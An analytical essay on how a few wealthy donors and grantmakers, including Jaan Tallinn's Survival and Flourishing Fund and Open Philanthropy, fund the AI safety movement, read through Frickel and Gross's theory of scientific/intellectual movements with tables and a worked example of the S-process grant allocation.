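# Concentrated philanthropic patronage as the resource base of the AI safety movement

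## What a scientific movement needs, and where it usually gets it

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, organizations and advocates who try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), or tests for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy, or recruit and train newcomers. Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the movement ethnographically, called it an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with common methods and assumptions about what matters. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper hostile to the movement, summarizes their account as describing branches with "overlapping funding networks". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarizing the same research, reports that members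 rely heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has a lot of sway over policy.

AI safety is a young field. In 2021 it still had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big machine learning conferences, and researchers still disputed whether the dangers it studies would ever materialize, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). Philanthropists had already taken an interest, and much of the movement's money has come from a handful of very rich donors. This is unusual, since most sciences rely mainly on universities and government grants. Whether the difference matters depends on what a scientific movement needs to last.

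### Frickel and Gross's theory

The American sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross gave an influential answer in "A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (2005). They define these movements as "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" that other scientists or intellectuals resist. The philosopher Daniel Little discusses this definition in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*.

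Resistance is essential to a scientific movement. If nobody objects to an idea, the people working on it are doing ordinary research. A movement tries to change who gets the attention, jobs and money in a field, so it is political even when its members would rather not think of it that way. It is also temporary, and either fades out or settles into something more stable, such as a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline.

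The research branch of AI safety fits this fairly well. People who lobby legislatures or run recruiting programs fit it less well and look more like members of an ordinary social movement.

Frickel and Gross don't try to explain a movement's success by the truth of its ideas. New ideas are "necessary but insufficient", as Frickel put it to Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*; somebody also has to organize support for them. The theory itself consists of four propositions, each with an "other things being equal" attached:

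- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the dominant ideas of the day.
- It is more likely to succeed when conditions around it give it access to key resources.
- It does better the more access it has to places where members can win over recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments.
- Its success depends on how well members frame its ideas to match the concerns of people already in the field.

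### Jobs, prestige and organizations

The proposition about resources bears most on donors. Frickel and Gross think a movement's chances depend partly on what the institutions around it can offer. A young biologist who backs a theory that most of her colleagues think is wrong, for example, still has to teach, publish and apply for grants, and some of the people she disagrees with will judge her papers. Meanwhile, she needs a salary, and someone has to book the room for the conference where she meets the other dissenters.

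According to Little, the resources Frickel and Gross have in mind include the job market, academic organizations and funding sources. *R5* (2023), one reader's notes on their article, divides the resources more finely into employment, intellectual prestige and organizational resources, and treats money and opportunities to publish as fundamental.

A scientific movement needs jobs to keep people working on its idea. People without a salary leave for other work, and students who see no jobs ahead mostly don't start. Academic jobs today are mostly in universities, so a movement's chances depend partly on how higher education is doing, a factor unrelated to the merits of its ideas.

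Prestige lowers the risk of joining a contentious movement. A scientist who joins mainly risks her professional reputation, so a movement recruits more easily if it lets members keep, recover or add to their standing. But prestige is limited. The sociologist Randall Collins argued that an intellectual field can give real attention to only a limited number of positions at a time. A group that monopolizes prestige can therefore badly hurt its competitors' chances of survival, although the competition isn't always zero-sum.

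Organizational resources are departments, channels of communication, formal organizations and the informal networks that sociologists call "invisible colleges". They help members find each other and coordinate, and they connect the movement to institutions outside science. People of lower status do much of the work. They run conferences, edit publications and carry out the routine research that makes a program look productive, which adds to its prestige.

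A donor can provide some of these things much faster than others. A donor can quickly pay salaries or found an institute, but the movement needs longer to gain standing among scientists who dislike it, and support from the wrong donor can even damage that standing.

### Why universities, and why independence

Frickel and Gross expect a movement's members to need secure academic posts eventually. Part of the reason is that they see movements as temporary. If a successful movement becomes a subfield or a discipline, it needs people in permanent jobs to teach it. Besides paying salaries, a department reproduces the movement's identity and culture by taking in graduate students, training them in a way of thinking and sending some of them to other departments. Tenure also lets a professor keep defending an unpopular idea after the grant has run out.

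*Meaningful public involvement*, which applies the theory to efforts to reform research institutions, similarly warns that a movement from below may have only a temporary effect there without support from authorities and senior staff. In *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, Hambrick and Chen trace the rise of strategic management and model a new academic field as a movement that seeks admittance by differentiating itself, mobilizing people and building legitimacy. On that model, established academics decide whether to admit the field, and a wealthy outside patron can't make that decision for them.

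Frickel and Gross use the term "intellectual opportunity structure" for the resources available to a movement considered together with its autonomy from those resources. Two movements might each employ fifty researchers. In the first, the researchers are paid by fifty different universities, most of which don't much care which side a professor takes. One foundation pays everyone in the second and reviews the grants every year. The movements are the same size, but the foundation can redirect the second movement's research by changing its mind, and the researchers know this when they decide what to work on.

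Universities have preferences too. A hostile department can decline to hire dissenters for decades, which is a large part of why movements seek outside money. A movement that stops depending on one supplier often comes to depend on another, so it matters how many suppliers it has and how easily each could leave.

### Two movements that took private money

A recent case in evolutionary biology shows what a foundation can add to a movement whose members already have university posts. Supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis argue that organisms and their environments shape evolution more than the standard, gene-centered theory allows. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025) applies Frickel and Gross's theory to the movement, using research done mostly in 2018 and 2019. The movement held its first meeting in Austria in 2008 and got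 wider attention in 2014, when the journal *Nature* ran a debate about it. Around 2016, several of its leaders won a $7.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, a private philanthropy interested in questions that involve both science and religion.

The grant made the movement much more visible and paid for coordinated research on its main claims. It also brought suspicion, because Templeton had supported researchers who later became prominent advocates of intelligent design, the view that evolution needed a designer. The foundation had since distanced itself from that view, but many biologists still distrusted it. The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that "as long as Templeton keeps handing out millions of dollars", there would be scientists with their hands out. Supporters felt that attacks on their scientific credibility made it harder to attract younger researchers. They hired science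 communicators, and the project added a section to its website answering critics, including a question about Templeton's money.

The grant helped the movement with research and visibility, but the movement lost some prestige. How much is hard to tell, because the critics also had plenty of scientific objections. The members were protected because they didn't need Templeton for a living. All fourteen people whom Veigl and colleagues formally interviewed were tenured professors, which was typical of the movement.

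*V. M. Bekhterev in Russian Child Science, 1900s–1920s* (Byford, 2016) compares two rival programs for the scientific study of children in pre-revolutionary Russia. Vladimir Bekhterev was a famous neurologist and professor who was good at raising money. From 1907 he ran a small institute for research on infants and toddlers, at first out of a flat, on fairly limited private donations. Because he needed donors, he could not define the institute's purpose too narrowly. Without having to be ordered to, he pitched it as educational innovation, an answer to eugenic fears about "degeneration", a patriotic contest with the Germans and a source of childcare advice.

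Bekhterev's competitor, Aleksandr Nechaev, had fallen out with his supervisor, failed his master's defense and lost his chance at a university career. He built his movement in teacher-training institutions instead, and it did better than Bekhterev's. This seems to count against the ideas that universities are essential and that a high-status leader helps.

Byford attributes the result mainly to the audience. Nechaev offered organized schoolteachers a simple message about experiments, while Bekhterev addressed parents and a small number of preschool staff in a difficult new vocabulary. Bekhterev also had much broader ambitions than child science and avoided taking sides within it. Donor funding therefore explains the breadth of his appeal to supporters better than it explains his defeat. Nechaev also had an institutional base, though a less prestigious one, attached to a profession that wanted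 what he offered. Child science as a whole never became a coherent discipline, even after the Soviet state took it over and made it official in the 1920s. A movement can evidently thrive outside the universities for a decade or two, but it is less clear whether it can become a stable discipline there.

### Money from people who are not members

Sociologists of ordinary social movements have argued about outside money for longer. In the early 1970s most of them explained a movement by its members' grievances and by how those members came to see themselves as a group. They assumed that members also provided the money, labor and leaders, and showed elites by their numbers that society had to change. McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, thought that few American movement organizations had ever fit this description. They proposed studying the resources that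 reach a movement from outside its membership, an approach they called resource mobilization.

McCarthy and Zald claimed that others had increasingly taken over the work a movement's members used to do. Full-time employees could now make a career in a movement, mass promotion campaigns did some of the persuading, and foundations and government paid some of the bills. If that is right, a movement can grow even when the number of angry people doesn't. They pointed out that commentators saw a great surge of participation in the 1960s, yet most Americans in surveys from 1955 and 1962 belonged to no voluntary association, and turnout in the 1968 presidential election was the lowest of the decade. This evidence is suggestive at best, since neither figure measures protest. They admitted that much of their argument was speculative, and they still accepted grievances as part of the explanation, but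 not as a sufficient one.

McCarthy and Zald also knew that the argument was uncomfortably close to one made by conservatives, who had long dismissed left-wing movements as the work of "outside agitators" with outside funding. They rejected most of that analysis but found "more than a kernel of validity" in it. Coyne's remark about Templeton is the same charge applied to biology, and any movement that depends on a patron's money can expect to hear it.

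Support from benefactor organizations can keep a movement group viable without making its tactics more moderate. Cress and Snow (1996) found this in *Mobilization at the Margins*, a field study of 15 organizations of homeless people in eight US cities. The members had very little to contribute themselves. Cress and Snow noted that sociologists had assumed for two decades that resources were decisive but had seldom tested it. They sorted the groups' resources into types and used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. They found three different combinations among the viable organizations, and some types of resource contributed more than others.

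The study covered only fifteen groups, and the benefactors of homeless protesters differ greatly from a billionaire with views on machine learning. It is still a counterexample to the assumption that funders always make the movements they support more moderate.

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied wealthier patrons of the American civil rights movement in their 1986 article "Channeling Black Insurgency". They found that elite patrons mostly reacted to protest that black communities had already built up, and that the patrons' money favored professional and more moderate organizations. The money didn't start the movement, but it affected which parts of it grew.

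The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cress and Snow asked whether a group changes its behavior once it has a benefactor, while Jenkins and Eckert looked at a whole movement. A patron can change a movement's mix of groups by choosing which ones to fund, without changing any single group or telling any grantee what to do. This may not matter much in a movement with many patrons, because their tastes will differ, but one dominant patron could steer a movement a great deal through selection alone.

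The line between members and outsiders is less clear in AI safety, because many of its donors and staff come from effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. A donor who believes in the cause has less reason than a nervous foundation to moderate it, but probably has firmer opinions about which research is worth doing. Open Philanthropy (2017), a major funder of AI safety, studied historical cases of philanthropic field-building that it chose partly for their resemblance to research on AI risk.

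### What to ask about a patron

Little's objection to Frickel and Gross applies to much of this literature. He finds very little about concrete mechanisms in their article, although they set out to give a general theory and insist that one must specify the precise mechanisms by which a field's surroundings shape a movement. In his reading, the article mostly lists conditions that make success more or less likely. He grants that it sketches some mechanisms, such as how a favorable job market helps, and he would gladly accept it as a set of generalizations about favorable conditions. But he thinks it lacks an account of how particular institutions, networks and sources of money worked in particular cases.

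The objection seems right, and it limits how much the theory can explain here. AI safety had access to resources, but that fact explains little. Movements also attract money because they are succeeding, so finding money and success together doesn't show which came first. The remedy is to trace the money through each case, mainly by asking three questions.

A year's stipend, an institute with a lease and an endowed professorship may cost similar sums over time, but they supply different things. Only some purchases bring the movement standing with people outside it. It also matters whether the work would have found another funder anyway, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

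The independence half of the opportunity structure depends on who or what could take a movement's funding away. A donor can change their mind, a donor's fortune can shrink, and a court can sometimes recover money that a grantee has already received. A promise of future grants is worth less than cash in the bank, and ten donors who all made their money in the same company are less independent of each other than they look.

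When a grant ends, trained people and published results remain, as do positions that someone else has agreed to pay for, but the salaries and rent it covered stop within months. Without Templeton's funding, the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis would have lost a coordinated research program but kept its professors. If a research group's whole staff depended on one foundation's annual grants and those grants stopped, the group would keep its papers, but its staff would have to look for other work.

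## Individual donors: Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the oldest organization in AI safety, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, outside the universities in 2000. It first aimed to hasten the arrival of machines more capable than people. By 2005 its staff had realized that such a machine might do enormous harm, possibly wiping out humanity, and they began working on that problem instead. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that a small group of private donors paid for the field's early work, and that MIRI's lead donor was Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder.

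### Thiel, Musk and Buterin

MIRI lists Thiel among its top contributors, with more than $1 million in total donations. Though small for a billionaire, that sum was large for an institute that had only a handful of employees for most of its first decade. Few of them had a background in technical AI research, so they would have struggled to win ordinary science grants. Campos and Schiff still credit MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford, with most of the early influential writing on AI risk. Researchers still use their vocabulary, including the word "alignment". Thiel's gifts seem to have bought a lot of intellectual influence per dollar, but not much standing among computer scientists.

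They also brought MIRI's people into contact with Thiel as an investor. Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. DeepMind was the first company to make building human-level general AI its mission, so Thiel was now funding an attempt to build such AI while remaining the main patron of the people warning about it.

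In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit in Massachusetts whose co-founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. The institute held an open competition for research grants and in July announced about $7 million for 37 projects, most of them led by academics. These grants were closer to the Templeton grant in evolutionary biology than to Thiel's support for MIRI, because they gave people who already had university posts a reason to work on a contentious subject, and those people still had their jobs when the grants ran out.

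At the end of 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others announced $1 billion for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The billion was a pledge, though Campos and Schiff treat it as a donation. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Even that was far more than anyone had given to AI safety before. How much of it counts as safety money is debatable, since OpenAI set out to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe.

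Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the largest of these gifts, at least on paper. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all their coins without his asking. In 2021 he gave many of them away, including a large batch to the Future of Life Institute. Politico reported in 2024 that the institute's batch had been worth more than $660 million.

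Nobody could have sold that many coins at once for that price. A market price reflects the latest trades, which involve a fairly small number of coins, and anyone selling a large share of the supply soon runs out of buyers at that level. The price fell sharply as soon as Buterin started giving his coins away. The headline figure was a poor guide to what the institute could spend, because its actual proceeds depended on when and how slowly it sold.

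The institute raised enough to make grants of its own. It started fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdocs, and in 2023 it joined Tallinn in funding a grant round, contributing about $1.5 million to four organizations. One clear advantage of an outright gift like Buterin's over yearly grants is that the donor can't decide to stop the next year.

### Tallinn's fortune and giving

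Jaan Tallinn has given more steadily than the other three. He is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, where he was one of the first engineers. Kahn (2020) reports in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn put his Skype money into European technology companies, and that a business publication estimated his net worth at $900 million in 2019. He has since acquired shares in the AI company Anthropic.

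Tallinn's worry about AI probably began a little before his early investment in DeepMind, where Kahn traces it. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, recalls first meeting Tallinn eight years earlier, when Tallinn had recently left Skype and gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI's founders had started. That was around 2010, the year DeepMind was founded.

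Besides the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. He gave to MIRI and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Musk also funded and which the university closed in 2024. Tallinn was also an early backer of OpenAI. Like Thiel and Musk, he funded both organizations that warned about advanced AI and companies trying to build it.

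One of Tallinn's more unusual gifts went to Faculty, a London AI company of which his investment firm owned just under 9%. He gave it 350 units of ether, the currency of Ethereum, in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, together worth about $750,000 when he gave them. The money helped Faculty hire several safety experts, who worked on present-day problems such as bias and opaque models. Tallinn told Kahn that methods for understanding today's systems might also make it safer to deploy systems smarter than people. He gave cryptocurrency because he kept most of his wealth in it and would have had to pay capital gains tax if he had sold it first.

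This also affected how much he promised to give. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, committed himself to a minimum level of giving for each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year:

- In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so he owed about $14.4 million. He gave $22 million, according to Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*.
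- In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reports $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software.

Tallinn gave well over his pledged minimum in both years, but the formula passed part of his investment risk on to the movement. The minimum nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 because ether rose, and a crash would have cut it just as fast. Within any one year it could only fall, because it was set by ether's lowest price that year. Buterin's fortune came from Ethereum, so the two donors were less independent of each other than they might look.

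Tallinn's stated priorities include ways of restricting AI, such as liability laws, certification of data centers, limits on the speed of development and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive projects, such as AI that assists human thinking, and safety controls built into computer hardware. Most of his money goes to work on advanced AI, but his grants have also supported longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

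### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Since 2019 much of Tallinn's giving has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organizes grant rounds and recommends gifts but doesn't manage the money itself. Tallinn and an occasional second funder make the gifts. The totals below add up the rounds listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for the last two rows, in SFF's later notices.

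| Year | Total, in millions of dollars | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | One, in the last quarter |
| 2020 | 5.4 | Two |
| 2021 | 19.4 | Two |
| 2022 | 18.1 | Two |
| 2023 | 42.3 | Two, including 9.6 from a sister program, Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 24.0 | Two, one of them for safety features in computer hardware |
| 2025 | 34.9 | One |
| 2026 | 20 to 40 (planned) | One main round and three on special themes |

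The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually gives out more than it forecasts. In 2025 it expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million but, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), recommended $34.3 million, with Tallinn as the only funder. The extra money is welcome, but a gap that large means applicants can't plan around the forecast.

About 86% of the 2025 money, or $29 million, went to AI work, based on what the 89 recipients had mostly done over the previous two years. Biosecurity was second, with roughly $2.6 million. The largest grants went to independent nonprofits, such as $2.0 million to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and $1.6 million each to the AI Policy Institute and MIRI. Nearly all the grants were for general support, so recipients could choose how to spend them, including on salaries and rent.

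Only three of the recommended grants, to groups at Cornell, Oxford and Toronto, name a university or its trust as the receiving charity. Together they come to about $580,000, less than 2% of the total. The true academic share is somewhat higher, because a few other recipients work closely with academics. But Tallinn's money mostly goes toward building organizations outside universities, and those organizations have no promise of further funding.

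For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each, partly to reach groups it had not funded before.

### How the S-process divides the money

SFF chooses grants by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". The process has changed over the years, but it works roughly like this:

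1. Groups apply, and "speculators", whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen, decide which of them get a small early grant. Any group that gets one is sure of a place in the round.
2. A handful of evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications. In 2021 Tallinn picked them for their range of views, with some randomness in the final choice.
3. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be, and how that value declines as the applicant gets more. An applicant might badly need its first $100,000, for example, but have only mediocre uses for the next $100,000.
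4. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it takes a small amount, $1,000 in the 2021 version, and assigns it to whichever applicant that recommender now values most at the margin.
5. The recommenders look at the result, argue about it and revise their numbers, and the algorithm runs again.
6. The funder enters similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each one directs. The funder can also adjust the final grants.

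In this example with made-up numbers, two recommenders, Mia and Omar, have $300,000 to divide among a research lab, a policy group and a training program. Each turn is worth $50,000 to keep the example short. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar from the first, second and third $50,000 given to each applicant.

| Applicant | Mia's values | Omar's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
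| Policy group | 7, 5, 3 | 8, 6, 4 |
| Training program | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Suppose the funder trusts them equally, so each gets three turns. Mia first picks the lab, which she scores at 10, and Omar picks the training program, which he scores at 9. Mia then picks the lab's second $50,000 (8), and Omar picks the policy group's first $50,000 (8) over the training program's second (7). On their last turns, Mia picks the lab again (6) and Omar picks the training program again (7). The lab gets $150,000, the training program $100,000 and the policy group $50,000.

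A committee that averaged the two sets of values would instead have given the policy group $100,000 and the training program only $50,000, because Mia values the training program so little. The S-process lets an applicant win funding when one recommender is enthusiastic and another is indifferent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) intends this, writing that the system favors things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

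Now suppose the funder trusts Omar twice as much as Mia, and gives him four turns to her two. Mia spends both of hers on the lab. Omar splits his evenly between the other two applicants, so all three get $100,000 each. The lab has lost a third of its grant, although neither recommender changed their mind.

The curves also reward applicants for asking for a lot. If the value of a dollar starts at *v* and falls in a straight line to zero at the last useful dollar, *L*, then after an applicant has received *x* dollars, the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*L*). For example, if a group starts at 10, has received $50,000, and can use $100,000 in all by a recommender's estimate, its next dollar is worth 5. If the group persuades her that it could use $200,000, its next dollar is worth 7.5, and it will keep winning turns for longer. Recommenders can bend the line to correct for this, but in 2021, at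 least, they didn't correct for it fully.

### Several judges, one fortune

The process seems to protect applicants from any one person's taste. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI got nothing from the six recommenders on the main track, but $756,000 overall. Most of it came from the three recommenders on the fairness track and from a simulated recommender that SFF added to average everybody's values. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $667,000 even though two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. Under an ordinary committee vote, either applicant might have received nothing.

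But Tallinn still has a great deal of control, because he decides how much each recommender's views count. SFF expected the three recommenders on its 2025 "freedom" track to direct $2 million to $4 million. They directed $14 million, nearly as much as the main track's six recommenders, presumably because Tallinn trusted their judgment.

Tallinn can also ignore SFF's process. In 2023 SFF recommended $223,000 for Tegmark's research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own authority. He and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. SFF says openly that funders "need not be limited by the outputs" of its process.

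The judges also come from a fairly small community. SFF has no formal tie to effective altruism, yet in the second round of 2021 most of the money went to applicants with explicit effective altruist branding. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was a main-track recommender in 2025, when MIRI got $1.6 million. The concern is reduced by the fact that nearly all of MIRI's money came from the freedom track, and the fund's 2021 rules barred recommenders from funding groups where they had a conflict of interest. But even a fair process can do little about blind spots that friends and colleagues share. The scholarship on this money is not fully independent of it either. Siméon Campos, first author on the history cited above, runs SaferAI, a nonprofit that Tallinn has funded.

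More applications have also made careful judgment harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that recommenders in the 2026 round faced over 200 applications even after the first filter and were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total. That allows about nine minutes per application, before accounting for meetings. He consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and still felt badly short of time. He remains positive about the process but says it was "clearly breaking down" under the load.

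He would also gladly have recommended far more money than the round had available. In late 2021, by contrast, any one recommender with control of the whole $9.6 million would have returned a good part of it because too few projects were worth funding. A decent group could then expect money from somebody. Now good applicants have to compete, so Tallinn's choice of judges matters more.

Having several recommenders distribute one donor's fortune makes a field less dependent on the donor's opinions, but no less dependent on the fortune. If ether crashed or Tallinn lost interest, every recommender's budget would shrink at the same time. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the S-process gives members of the movement some autonomy in choosing among projects, but they still have only one supplier.

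SFF's matching pledges are a more direct attempt to fix this. Tallinn promises an applicant a sum if it first raises money from other people. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations were pledges of this kind. Tallinn called it an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". A match helps only if it brings in new donors, and it does little if a group's existing supporters would have given anyway.

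### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, started a platform that applies the S-process to several donors' money at once. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a planned first round of $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23 and further rounds every three months. Donors can rank projects themselves or rank evaluators and defer to them. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%.

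When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one brings $10 million and the other $5 million, and both want a group to receive $90,000, the first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. If the second donor wants the group to receive $120,000, she pays the extra $30,000 alone. This removes the temptation to hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. No donor can veto another's grant, and any donor can leave until the round is final.

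Habryka also dropped some of the rules that made SFF slow. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. Matching pledges get no boost. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator, planned to skip anything outside his main interests.

Because the platform has several donors, a group dropped by one could in principle find another without reapplying. But the list for the first round was less varied than it looks. Tallinn had offered $10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, about $5 million. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $5 million between them. Caleb Parikh manages both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, pooled funds that give mainly to AI work and would add about $2 million each. The evaluators, who include Habryka, also overlap with SFF's. Habryka's organization received $1.3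 million from SFF's 2025 round.

These offers, plus about $300,000 from two smaller donors, total roughly $24 million, with more than 60% coming from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on the others contributing $10 million. The donors other than Tallinn and Moskovitz had offered only about $9.3 million, so if Moskovitz had withdrawn, the round would also have lost Tallinn's money unless one of them gave a little more.

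## Open Philanthropy: one grantmaker builds much of a field

The roughly $5 million that Dustin Moskovitz offered Lightcone Commons is a small part of what he gives to AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2025 the organization committed more than twice as much to AI safety as Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for all causes since 2019.

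### Who decides where the money goes

After Facebook, Moskovitz co-founded Asana, a work-management software company. In 2011 he and Tuna started Good Ventures, a foundation that soon began working with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It funds many causes besides AI, including global health and farm animal welfare. For most of its history it operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

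Open Philanthropy's staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking money in the field. One employee investigates a candidate and argues for a grant, a colleague approves it, and Good Ventures or a related fund pays. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That year the grantmaker approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after its staff first talked to him about the idea.

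Moskovitz and Tuna limit which grants the staff can make. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities that the staff consider outstanding, such as grants to some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. In 2024 the couple stopped funding several whole areas. A grantee can therefore lose its funding either because a program officer is unimpressed or because the donors no longer want to be associated with that kind of work.

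For years, Open Philanthropy had very few program officers working on AI safety. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only employee whose main job was funding technical research on AI safety, and a colleague wrote that a shortage of grantmakers was holding the program back. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that Open Philanthropy also funds, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. By 2026 the grantmaker had about 70 people working on AI, by the *Bulletin*'s estimate, but it still named staff time as the main limit on its giving. Even a very rich patron can apparently leave good projects unfunded because its staff don't have time to assess them.

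### Spending from 2015 to 2025

Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety varies widely from year to year, mostly because of a few very large grants. The table's totals through 2022 come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data project on the field's history. Its 2023 total comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which analyzed public grant databases. The 2024 and 2025 totals are Open Philanthropy's own and cover more kinds of work.

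| Year | Total, in millions of dollars | Largest grant, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 1.2, for the Future of Life Institute's research competition |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 5.6, for a new center at Berkeley |
| 2017 | 43.2 | 30, for OpenAI |
| 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022 together | about 98 | 55, for a new center at Georgetown (2019) |
| 2021 | 81.7 | about 39, to renew the Georgetown center |
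| 2023 | 46 | – |
| 2024 | 168 (wider definition) | – |
| 2025 | 351 (wider definition) | – |

The combined row is the *Genealogy*'s ten-year total of about $304.5 million minus the figures for the other years, so it is approximate.

Without the largest grants, the program spent about $1 million in 2016, $13 million in 2017 and roughly $43 million in 2021. It averaged about $11 million a year over the four years of the combined row. Spending still grew rapidly, but the 2017 spike disappears, along with most of the apparent fall from 2021 to 2023.

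The totals also count each grant entirely in the year it was awarded, even if it covered several years. OpenAI's $30 million covered three years and Georgetown's first $55 million covered five, so they provided about $10 million and $11 million a year. A year with few new awards therefore didn't necessarily mean less money for people whose salaries came from earlier grants.

Most of the jump from 2023 to 2024 comes from the change of definition. For 2024, the *Genealogy* found about $28 million for technical safety in the public grants database, while Open Philanthropy itself gave a figure of about $50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counted $63.6 million for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's later figure of $168 million covers technical safety, security and field-building (including training and recruiting), and presumably also includes grants that the public database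 lacks. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggested that the database might be missing up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI.

The doubling from 2024 to 2025 is easier to trust, because both figures use the same definition. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to this work in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, nearly as much as the whole program committed in 2024, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will scale up alignment research.

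Open Philanthropy gives two main reasons for moving quickly. Its staff think AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors, and want organizations to be big enough to use their money when it comes. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. The argument makes sense, but grantees that expand this way take on payrolls that only very large donors can sustain.

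### Jobs, prestige and organizations

When Open Philanthropy began working on AI in 2015, the field offered few obvious projects to fund. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a colleague's 2020 post asking whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger, or increase it by pushing development toward countries with lower standards. Nobody knew the answer, so the grantmaker funded academic research, policy institutes and training, hoping the people involved would be useful once the answers were clearer. In Frickel and Gross's terms, it set out to build the movement's resource base before it knew exactly how the movement should use those resources.

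The simplest way for Open Philanthropy to build the field was to help people get jobs in it. It gave scholarships and career-transition grants to people who wanted to move into AI safety, and it supported MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS reports that 80% of the people it trains later work on making AI safe or secure, some of them for AI companies or the US government. Those jobs make the movement less dependent on donors because the companies and the government pay the salaries. But safety researchers at AI companies then depend on employers that also want to release AI products.

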